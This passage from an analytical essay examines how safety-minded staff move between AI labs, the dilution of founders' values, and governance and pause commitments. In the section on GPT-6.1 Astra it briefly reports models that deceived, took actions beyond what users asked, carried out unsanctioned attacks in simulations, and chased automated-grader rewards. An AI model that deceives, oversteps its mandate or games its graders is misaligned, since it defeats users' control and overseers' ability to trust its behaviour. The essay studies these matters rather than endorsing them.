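Comparing safety researchers with other staff at the same lab could separate concern about safety from most of these explanations. Safety researchers and data-centre engineers, for example, see the same share price and the same products. If 20 safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way, and the ratio for data-centre engineers was only four to one, concern about safety would be the obvious reason for the difference. SignalFire and Zeki have the profiles to attempt this comparison, but neither has published flows between the labs broken down by safety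 role.

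## What happens to the lab that safety-minded people leave?

Losing 14 safety staff barely changes the average opinion in a company of 1,000. It could still matter a lot if nobody else raises the same objections, or if their departure makes more people want to leave.

### Losing the people who complain

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave ("exit") or stay and press for improvement ("voice"). His starting point was Nigeria's railways, which ran badly despite competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains that the businesses with most reason to complain had already switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so managers didn't much mind the lost revenue, and they no longer heard the complaints. Hirschman thought public schools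 could decline in the same way if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

Exit therefore does the most damage when managers lose little by ignoring it. Managers at AI labs probably notice some departures much more than others. A lab may fall behind if a leading model-builder joins a competitor, but it can still release its next model on time if a policy researcher leaves, and one fewer person will be there to object to it.

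Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts Brian Barry's 1974 objection to how Hirschman related exit and voice. Barry pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, since people can criticize an organization as they leave it or stay and keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements threatened the equity of anyone who left and criticized the company. Critics therefore tended to leave without speaking out, the combination that weakens voice most.

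Scholars also disagree about whether voice works without a threat to leave. In a 2017 formal model by Clark, Golder and Golder, which Schoppa describes, a government gives way to a citizen only if it needs the citizen more than it minds the concession and the citizen would rather leave than put up with the policy. A star researcher with offers from three rivals meets both conditions, while a junior employee may meet neither.

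Schoppa replies that people who can't leave also have power, because they have every reason to organise. He thinks leaders respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in between. Many lab employees may be in between. They could find another job, so they have less reason to organise, but they would lose so many unvested shares that a threat to leave would be hard to believe.

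### When one departure leads to the next

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compares a cult whose prophecy has failed to a group of trapped atoms. When the fastest atoms escape, they take more than their share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are cooler on average. He suggests that sceptics similarly leave the cult first, which makes it more fanatical even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Other members then become the outliers. His main example comes from the book *When Prophecy Fails*, whose reliability is now disputed, but the effect of departures on a group's average doesn't depend on that example.

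The cautious people in an AI lab act as a brake. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 people, with ten at each level of a caution scale from 1 to 10. Anyone more than 2.6 points above the current average feels out of place and leaves.

| Round | Who leaves | People left | Their average caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 5.5 |
| 1 | Levels 9 and 10 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Level 8 | 70 | 4.0 |
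| 3 | Level 7 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Nobody | 60 | 3.5 |

Half of the 40 leavers were content at the start. The people at levels 7 and 8 left only because others had.

The sequence stops by itself because each time the top level leaves, the maximum falls by a full point but the average by only half a point, so the most cautious person left is closer to the average. It could continue if, as Yudkowsky describes, the people who stay hear only one side and become more extreme. If everyone at levels 1 to 5 became half a point less cautious, the average would fall to 3.1 and the people at level 6 would leave too.

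Hiring can stop the sequence earlier, but only if the recruits are unusually cautious. If the lab replaces the people who left with recruits spread evenly over the scale, the cautious ones soon feel out of place too, and the average still ends up near 3.5. If it instead hires 20 people at level 7 after the first round, those at level 8 still leave but those at level 7 stay, and the average settles at 4.7.

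The people at levels 9 and 10 may also have enough leverage to change the lab's policy without leaving. If the lab can't build its next model without them, it may change the policy to keep them.

Sometimes too few people leave to set off further departures. If a company of 1,000 with the same spread of opinion lost 14 people from level 10, its average would fall by 0.06. People at level 8 would not follow unless it fell by more than 0.1. Hiring 700 people with an average of 5.0 would then lower the average by a further 0.18, so in a fast-growing company hiring can change the average more than departures do.

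But people may compare themselves with their own team instead of the whole company. In a safety team of 30 with an average of 8, losing 14 people at level 9 would lower the average to 7.1. Evaporative cooling could therefore empty a safety team while hardly affecting the rest of the company.

### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders left. That July it removed Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role and gave his safety responsibilities to another team. In October, when Miles Brundage resigned, it also broke up the AGI Readiness team he had advised. According to his message to colleagues, which the Obsolete Newsletter published, all of the team's members except the economists joined other teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team.

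OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) by Intelligibberish, an anonymous blog whose report therefore carries less weight. If it is right, OpenAI disbanded two teams responsible for some of the AGI Readiness work within sixteen months.

Moving people to other teams may not end their work, but it removes a group whose leader could speak for it, which makes objecting more of an individual risk. Brundage's message suggests that colleagues already saw objecting as a personal risk. Some had told him they were sad he was leaving because he had been willing to raise concerns. He replied that people usually overestimate the consequences of speaking up, and that they had an obligation to do so even when it was hard.

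This is close to what Hirschman would predict, but departures can't be the whole explanation. The Obsolete Newsletter, citing Fortune, notes that the Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. The team was therefore losing arguments while its leaders were still there. Weak voice helped to cause the departures, which may then have weakened voice at OpenAI further.

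There are also signs of evaporative cooling. Kokotajlo, for instance, decided to leave after three safety-focused board members lost their seats. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He is only one observer, though, and OpenAI's staff may have differed from Anthropic's in the same way before 2024.

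A long decline in concern is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's senior people were writing by then. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it absurd to race ahead at all costs, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a real loss of control was "entirely possible" without action (Axios). The Hugging Face break-in that July may have changed more minds than any resignation. The model above assumes that nobody's opinion changes, a poor assumption for that year.

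### The influence of those who stayed

By October 2026, a small number of elite researchers were challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other labs, according to Curi. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late, a California bill requiring independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

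Their power seems to come from being hard to replace, as the formal model would predict. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Most of these researchers are needed to build models and don't have safety titles. OpenAI could lose half its safety staff and still have to listen to safety concerns if enough of its model-builders shared them.

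The employees who claim this influence have an interest in seeming influential, and the complaint from Washington may be meant to pressure the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said its policies ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. OpenAI also did not support every audit. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of working to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts (Axios).

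OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October may have made others more reluctant to object. The company denies that it fired them for their warnings (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026), but colleagues who believe the three may conclude that Brundage underestimated the risk of speaking up.

The three researchers kept some influence after leaving. Noovo Info's *Licenciés par OpenAI* (2026) reports that they publicly urged OpenAI not to build AI whose reasoning humans can't read, and that one of the company's research leaders said he fully agreed. Agreeing is easy, so a better test would be whether OpenAI turned down a more capable model because humans couldn't read its reasoning.

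### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

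*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI made the decision the day before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Because OpenAI acted at a commercial cost and without an order from a regulator, the decision is better evidence of caution than a petition or an essay. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the departures of 2024 left nobody able to stop a launch.

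But OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure at the time:

- In June, the US government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).
- In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework.
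- On the day it cancelled the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the already released GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety.
- The next day, AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

Some of the pressure from Washington was against slowing down. Earlier that month, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't (Axios). But a company that had to explain a recent break-in still had good reason not to release a more deceptive model that week.

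Outside pressure seems to explain why OpenAI was willing to accept the commercial loss, but not how it knew there was a problem. Employees had to design the alignment tests, run them before the launch and report a bad result to people who wanted to release the model. The British institute found worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra too, but published its findings after that model was on sale. Without its staff's work, OpenAI might have had no result to act on, and it might have released the model anyway if there had been no outside pressure.

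The higher bar may not have lasted. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, as "pretty misaligned", with a tendency to expand its tasks and to aim for whatever an automated grader would reward. Mowshowitz was giving his impression rather than rerunning OpenAI's tests, so the model may have passed them. OpenAI did make lasting changes to its procedures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

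This happened two years after the main wave of safety departures, when OpenAI was much larger. It shows that the company could still act cautiously, but not that it was as cautious as it would have been if those people had stayed.

### Should safety-minded people leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, published an open letter to the people he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He told them it was time to leave the frontier AI companies if they truly put safety first. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a responsible company or country must build advanced AI first, because he thinks none is ready to do so safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate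 in time.

Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he distrusts how people weigh those reasons. He says he played down the risks of his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also quotes Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among colleagues who accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. In Barry's terms, these colleagues neither leave nor speak.

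Bengio has a stake in the answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter says LawZero needs people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so he could offer people leaving labs somewhere to go. The introduction to Wiblin (2026), an interview with Bengio recorded that April, notes that critics doubt his design would be technically sound in practice. They also fear it will arrive too late, because keeping up with the leading models is so expensive.

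The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a related case against joining a lab at all. It argues that most safety work at labs enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems of alignment, and that pressure inside the labs distorts what employees think and say. If so, working at a lab may change the views of people who joined to reform it.

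People inside the labs had been arguing about this before the letter. As he left OpenAI in 2024, Brundage told his colleagues that it was an "incredibly high impact" place to work and needed employees committed to careful decisions. Hubinger supported Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic, saying he believed the company was trying its best. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior AI developers are more concerned about extinction, and that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan).

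Marks's observation weakens the simplest arguments for both staying and leaving. If the most senior people are already the most worried, another worried employee may not change much, because competition keeps the lab from slowing down. If safety-minded people leave, a competitor facing the same pressure would fill the gap. A rule that bound every lab would help with both problems, and employees have been able to push for one from inside and outside the labs.

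Coxon's resignation suggests that people who leave a lab and those who stay can help each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe how public attention to AI risk surged after his announcement and grew further when the chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown. Earlier resignations with similar warnings had much less effect. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public was readier to listen after the Hugging Face incident and that year's breakthroughs. Nolan adds that this time, current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. If Hubinger and Marks had already left, his claims would have been easier to dismiss as those of a disgruntled former employee.

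Public exits also affect who applies next. The Obsolete Newsletter argues that they put pressure on a lab and may make regulation more likely, but also discourage other safety-minded people from joining. Losing those recruits could do harm if the lab's leaders are open to persuasion, but matters little if they will never change their minds. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a lab's leaders can be persuaded, and by whom.

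### What evidence would settle it?

How much a safety researcher achieves by staying at a lab depends on who, if anyone, would replace them. Suppose the researcher would stop one dangerous release in 50, and their replacement would stop one in 60. Staying prevents one additional dangerous release in 300. If the lab would leave the job empty, or fill it with someone who never objects, staying prevents the full one in 50. Outsiders mostly don't know who replaced each safety researcher who left, though the labs do.

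Records of disputed releases would be even more useful. They would need to show who objected and when, what the tests found, and whether the launch changed before any reporter, regulator or investor got involved. If objections often changed launches when outside pressure was low, that would support staying. If they worked only after a public scandal, outside pressure would deserve more of the credit, and people who can create it by leaving would have a stronger case for doing so. We can't tell which is true from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because staff concern and outside pressure were both high.

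A lab could similarly test Bengio's claim that internal safety work mostly makes models easier to ship. It could compare the months of delay caused by failed safety tests with the months saved when safety researchers fixed a problem that would have held up a launch. The comparison would need care, since a fix can make a model both safer and quicker to release.

To find out whether staying makes people less concerned, someone would have to ask the same employees the same questions every year, and keep asking those who leave. If the stayers became less worried while similar people who had left did not, that would support the warning about pressure inside the labs. If both groups' views changed in the same way, events would be a better explanation. The July 2026 petition is a partial starting point because it names hundreds of people at several labs who held a similar view on the same date.

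## How long does a founding group's difference last as a company grows?

Suppose eleven committed people start a lab and hire from a pool in which 30% are committed. When the lab has 100 staff, about 38% are committed. At 1,000 staff the figure is 31%, because the founders, though as committed as ever, are now only about 1% of the company.

If there are F founders, all committed, and a share h of the people they hire is committed, then the committed share at a headcount of N is

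h + (1−h)F/N

The second term is what the founders themselves add, and it halves each time the company doubles.

| Committed share of recruits | At 11 staff | At 100 | At 1,000 | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 38% | 31% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 82% | 80% | 80% |

Once a company has more than a few hundred staff, the number of founders hardly matters. A lasting difference has to come from whom they hire, who leaves, what people come to believe after they join, and what the company's rules allow.

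Anthropic is well past that size. Its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody left, 82% of the staff had been there for 21 months or less. If 80% of the 940 were committed and 30% of later recruits were, 39% of the company would now be committed. If 60% of the recruits were committed, the figure would be 64%.

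Anthropic's early staff are now a tiny minority. The company had about 190 employees in 2022, based on figures from Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. If people have left at the rate implied by SignalFire's two-year retention figure of 80%, about 125 of those 190 are still there, or 2% of the current staff.

Amodei has tried to restrain growth before. In November 2024 he said the company had gone from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then slowed hiring to maintain quality. He described quality as "talent density", meaning senior people from top companies and physicists who learn fast, which isn't the same as safety commitment. The company still grew more than fivefold after that.

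### Leaving, persuasion and movement between rivals

Departures can restore a difference that hiring has diluted, but only slowly in a fast-growing company. Suppose 30% of recruits are committed, and each year 5% of committed staff leave, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a company that only replaces its leavers, the committed share eventually rises to 63%, because uncommitted staff leave sooner. In a company growing 2.7-fold a year, as Anthropic has since the end of 2024, it settles at only 32% or 33%. High retention is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic has kept its early character. Its character will depend more on who leaves once growth slows.

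Persuasion can work faster. Suppose a hypothetical lab doubles at the start of every year, and 30% of its recruits are again committed. During each year, a fifth of the uncommitted staff become committed and a tenth of the committed staff lose their conviction. The committed share settles at about 47% at the end of each year, and it would rise to 67% if hiring stopped.

Anthropic puts a lot of effort into persuading its staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which excerpts a Washington Post report, describes how Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. The Post lists some beliefs that staff treat as obvious: AI that supersedes humans is inevitable, the United States must limit China's AI development, and Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious. Someone could hold all of these beliefs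 and still be unwilling to give up speed or money for safety. A company could therefore pass on its founders' outlook without passing on much of their commitment to safety.

Migration also usually narrows the gap between groups, as it did between the villages described earlier. Even hiring from a rival can narrow it. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people, 60% of them committed, hires 500 people from a rival of 2,000 that is 20% committed. If the 500 are typical of the rival, the first lab falls to 47% and the rival stays at 20%, so the gap narrows from 40 points to 27. If 60% of the 500 are committed, the first lab stays at 60% while the rival falls to 7%, and the gap widens to 53. So the large flow of engineers from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic could have preserved or reduced Anthropic's difference, depending on which engineers moved.

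### What research on other companies has found

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. He compared American industries and found that their workforces still differed in ways that reflected the era in which each industry arose. Later researchers called this imprinting. Stinchcombe gave three reasons why a founding structure might last: it may still be efficient, tradition and vested interests may protect it, or the organisation may face no competitor with a better structure, which AI labs can't count on.

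The most relevant evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton. It studied 100 high-tech firms in Silicon Valley in 1994 and added 75 more in 1995, oversampling large and young firms, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. *Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the number of firms tracked at 167. The researchers interviewed founders about what should attach employees to the firm, how to coordinate and control their work, and how to choose them. They used the answers to identify five "blueprints", which they called commitment, engineering, star, bureaucracy and autocracy.

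Commitment here means attachment to the firm, not to safety. A commitment firm hires people who fit its culture and relies on colleagues to keep each other in line. A star firm hires exceptionally talented people and gives them interesting work and a lot of freedom. Anthropic looks like a mixture of the two, since it interviews everyone about culture but also talks about talent density.

Baron, Burton and Hannan, in *The Road Taken*, used the first 100 firms, all within their first decade, and found that founders' blueprints shaped how the firms later managed their staff. Companies could change their blueprint, but Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that doing so increased staff turnover, which harmed later performance. The extra turnover appeared to be concentrated among the most senior employees, which they read as a sign of disenchantment among the old guard.

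*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared changing a firm's blueprint with replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. It measured whether each firm survived, whether it went public, and how its valuation changed. Changing the blueprint did more damage. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary (2007), hiring an outside chief executive did not by itself significantly raise the failure rate, and the outcome depended on whether the firm kept its original blueprint through the handover. A summary of Hsu, Baron and colleagues, in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, reports that changing the blueprint tripled the likelihood of failure.

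That number should be treated with caution, because a firm already in trouble has more reason to rethink how it manages people. The blueprints also describe employment, not beliefs about the world. A lab could keep the same interviews, flat hierarchy and staff loyalty while becoming much less cautious about what it builds.

New companies also inherit habits from the firms their founders left, including some that nobody set out to copy. Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and traced where each new firm's founders had worked before. He found that founders took resources and routines with them, which improved the new firm's chances of survival and reduced the old firm's. In a later paper on the same firms, he found that new firms were more likely to promote women to leading positions if their founders came from firms where women already held them. Anthropic's founders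 likewise brought experience and methods from OpenAI, as well as complaints about it. Several of them had built GPT-3, and Anthropic too set out to train ever larger models.

In Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson's 2010 model of why such companies start, employees and managers see different evidence about which strategy is best, and an employee leaves to start a firm when they disagree enough. They argue that this fits what historians and economists have found in industries such as cars, lasers and semiconductors, where successful firms produce more spin-offs. The people in the model disagree about facts, not values. If that also describes the Anthropic split, the two labs could become more alike as they learn the same things about AI, without either losing conviction.

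The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how a company could stay distinctive without anyone planning it. In his 1987 attraction–selection–attrition model, people apply to companies whose members resemble them, companies choose applicants who fit, and those who don't fit leave, so each company should fill up with similar people. In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested this with personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation were more alike than they would be by chance.

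It matters how much more alike colleagues are, and statistical significance can't settle that in a sample this large. By the formula given earlier for random groups, chance alone would put about 1.1% of the variance between the 142 organisations. A share of 1.4% would be statistically significant, yet almost all the variation would still be within organisations. The study also measured people at only one point in time, so it could not show whether attraction, selection or attrition had produced the similarity. A 2005 study of 32 organisations by Tomas Giberson, Christian Resick and Marcus Dickson came closer to the founder question, and found some resemblance between leaders and their staff in personality and values.

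### Who joins Anthropic, and why

Anthropic began with strong attraction and selection. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good (Nolan). Even recruits for back-office jobs had to pass a "culture interview", according to former employees and an archived careers page that the Post consulted. One hiring manager described it in a text message as a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

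Recruits could also show their commitment with money. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He was writing from memory about a junior role in 2022 and 2023. His own motives for joining were mixed. He was torn between Anthropic and a short contract at OpenAI, and says he decided when a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington trusted him.

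People have gained more reasons to apply since then. At the price Anthropic sold its shares for in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). Amodei wrote that month that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says rivals have sometimes copied the practice as a result, which would narrow the gap between labs by making rivals more like Anthropic. He has an interest in believing that people join for such reasons, and candidates have an interest in telling him so.

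Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant remembered an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and the stock went to zero. Two former employees told Axios they were not asked this question when they interviewed, though posts on an anonymous workplace forum say it was asked in 2025. Asking it now makes sense if the company has noticed that growth could dilute its founders' commitment to safety.

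A hypothetical answer requires much less commitment than a pledge, however. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and future applicants can read a post on the forum by someone who admitted to being unhappy at the idea of worthless stock and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

Suppose 30% of applicants are committed and 90% of them pass the interview. For 60% of recruits to be committed, the interviewers must reject about three in four uncommitted applicants. If coaching lets half of the uncommitted applicants pass, only 44% of recruits are committed. If coaching has no effect but the appeal of owning shares in the company halves the proportion of applicants who are committed, to 15%, then 38% of recruits are committed.

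Anthropic can still attract people whose main concern is safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a philanthropic funder, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design Claude's character. In July 2026, Anthropic's staff, most of them recent recruits, were still about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the petition on pacing AI development. Seven founders among thousands of people can't account for that difference directly, so it must come from recruitment, persuasion, or a workplace where signing feels safe.

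The petition could also provide a direct test for dilution. Hundreds of Anthropic's signers gave their names, and many people list their start dates online. If people who joined in 2026 were much less likely to sign than people who joined in 2022, that would suggest newer recruits are less committed, although they may also be more nervous about signing anything.

### Who controls the rules

Founders who hold enough votes can still decide what a company does, even when they are only seven of its 5,300 people. According to Anthropic's registration statement, all seven co-founders belong to a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra votes, and that the aim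 was to protect them from outside shareholders. The founders therefore strengthened their formal control as their share of the workforce fell towards 0.1%.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company had been developing the idea for the trust since the company was founded. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually most of them. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who had overseen the development of more than 35 medicines.

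The trust's majority depended on filling all four of its seats, though. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, found that one was vacant that October. This left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. Hastings co-founded Netflix and Liddell was once Microsoft's finance chief, so these choices fit Mowshowitz's description of a good governance body that isn't a safety body.

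The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which could preserve the founders' values if they choose like-minded people. But with only five trustees, one or two appointments could shift the group's outlook a long way. Trustees can also leave for the company they are meant to oversee. Tino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, stepped down to take a job at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also reads the registration statement as allowing the founders, together with the employees, to overrule the trust. The filing creates a special class of employee shares that can vote only on certain matters. If his reading is right, rules can't fully protect the founding values from dilution, because the people hired during the company's rapid growth will help decide whether the rules stay in place.

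### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a founding-era promise can change while the founders are still in charge. The company published the first version in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version defined levels of capability and the protections required at each, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, between October 2024 and May 2025, revised the policy but kept this core.

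Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic (2026) said the new version reinforced what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

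By July, Anthropic had given up a promise to stop on its own but had taken on more duties to explain itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contained a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, procedures for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Critics saw this as a breach of faith. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had never told him the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar. He considered it a massive change to make an unconditional promise conditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now expect no lab to let safety promises get in the way of its business.

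### Dilution, changed minds or outside pressure?

Dilution is the weakest explanation for this change, because newer staff don't write the policy and the founders could have kept the promise. Dilution may still affect daily work. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety.

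The founders may have changed their minds, but probably not about how dangerous AI is. In a 2022 internal memo, which the Post found in court records, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. In September 2025 he told an audience in Washington that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly. The wording differs, but nothing suggests he had become less worried.

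It is harder to tell what he would give up because of that fear. He wrote in November 2026 that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely (Fore). On the day the shares began trading, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Yet Mowshowitz understood the registration statement, filed less than a month earlier, to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The speech was not a binding promise, and the company's policy is now weaker than what he said in it.

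Anthropic's own explanation is outside pressure. This is plausible, since rivals were catching up and governments had passed few binding rules. It is also the most flattering explanation, because it puts the blame on competitors and legislators. Anthropic also chose much of this pressure when it decided to build frontier models, sell them, and raise $81 billion from public investors. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the stock market listing to test its priorities further.

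The founding values may instead have survived without ever ruling out racing. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan). A former employee described a similar attitude to the Post, that because Anthropic is responsible, it is responsible for Anthropic to acquire more power. Founders who believed this in 2021 could in 2026 drop their 2023 promise to pause without having changed their values. In that case, either the promise departed from the founding strategy or the founders expected never to have to keep it.

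These explanations predict different behavior. If competition forced the change, Anthropic should lobby hard for a law or treaty that binds its rivals, and restore a firm commitment to pause once one takes effect. If the founders have become less willing to give things up, they should find objections to such a law when it comes close to passing. If the main problem is dilution, the company's conduct should worsen in the many small decisions that founders never see, even while its official policy stays the same.

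The Stanford findings suggest watching long-serving employees as well, because a real change in how the company works should push them out in particular. Coxon isn't an example, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Long-serving employees also hold some of the largest fortunes, so they can now afford to leave for any reason. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the first day of trading. If many of them leave, their stated reasons and destinations will be better evidence of whether the company has changed than the number of departures.

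### Staying small and losing founders

Safe Superintelligence limited dilution by hiring few people. It had ten employees in September 2024, when it announced that it had raised $1 billion, and Daniel Gross told Reuters that the founders spent hours checking whether candidates had good character. By March 2025 it had about 20 employees, according to The Wall Street Journal, and its three founders were only about 15% of the company. If all three were committed to safety but hired without selecting for it from a pool in which 30% of people were committed, about 40% of the company would have been committed. Careful selection therefore mattered almost as much as it would in a large firm.

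A single departure can easily change a company as small as Safe Superintelligence. It lost one of its three founders when Gross left for Meta, while a single departure among Anthropic's founders would remove one of seven. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it has no customers to lose if it delays, but it still has investors. It has not yet had to choose between a safer model and an earlier launch, as its larger rivals have.

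Thinking Machines lost founders much faster. Within a year of its launch in February 2025, at least three of its co-founders had left: Andrew Tulloch for Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz for OpenAI. Such departures differ from dilution because they change the founding group itself. The case is a poor test of whether safety commitment lasts, since Murati did not present the company as a breakaway over safety, but it does show that an unusual group of founders can scatter before the company has grown enough to dilute them.

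All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have stayed for nearly six years. Shared conviction, the value of their shares, or both may have kept them together. If the Stanford results carry over, the company need not change much when they leave, as long as their successors choose and manage people the same way.

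## Did the sorting change how the labs behave?

If some of what set Anthropic's founders apart has survived the company's growth, Anthropic should behave differently from OpenAI. The broadest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas up to early June 2026. The experts gave letter grades, which the institute converted into numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F) and averaged.

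| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
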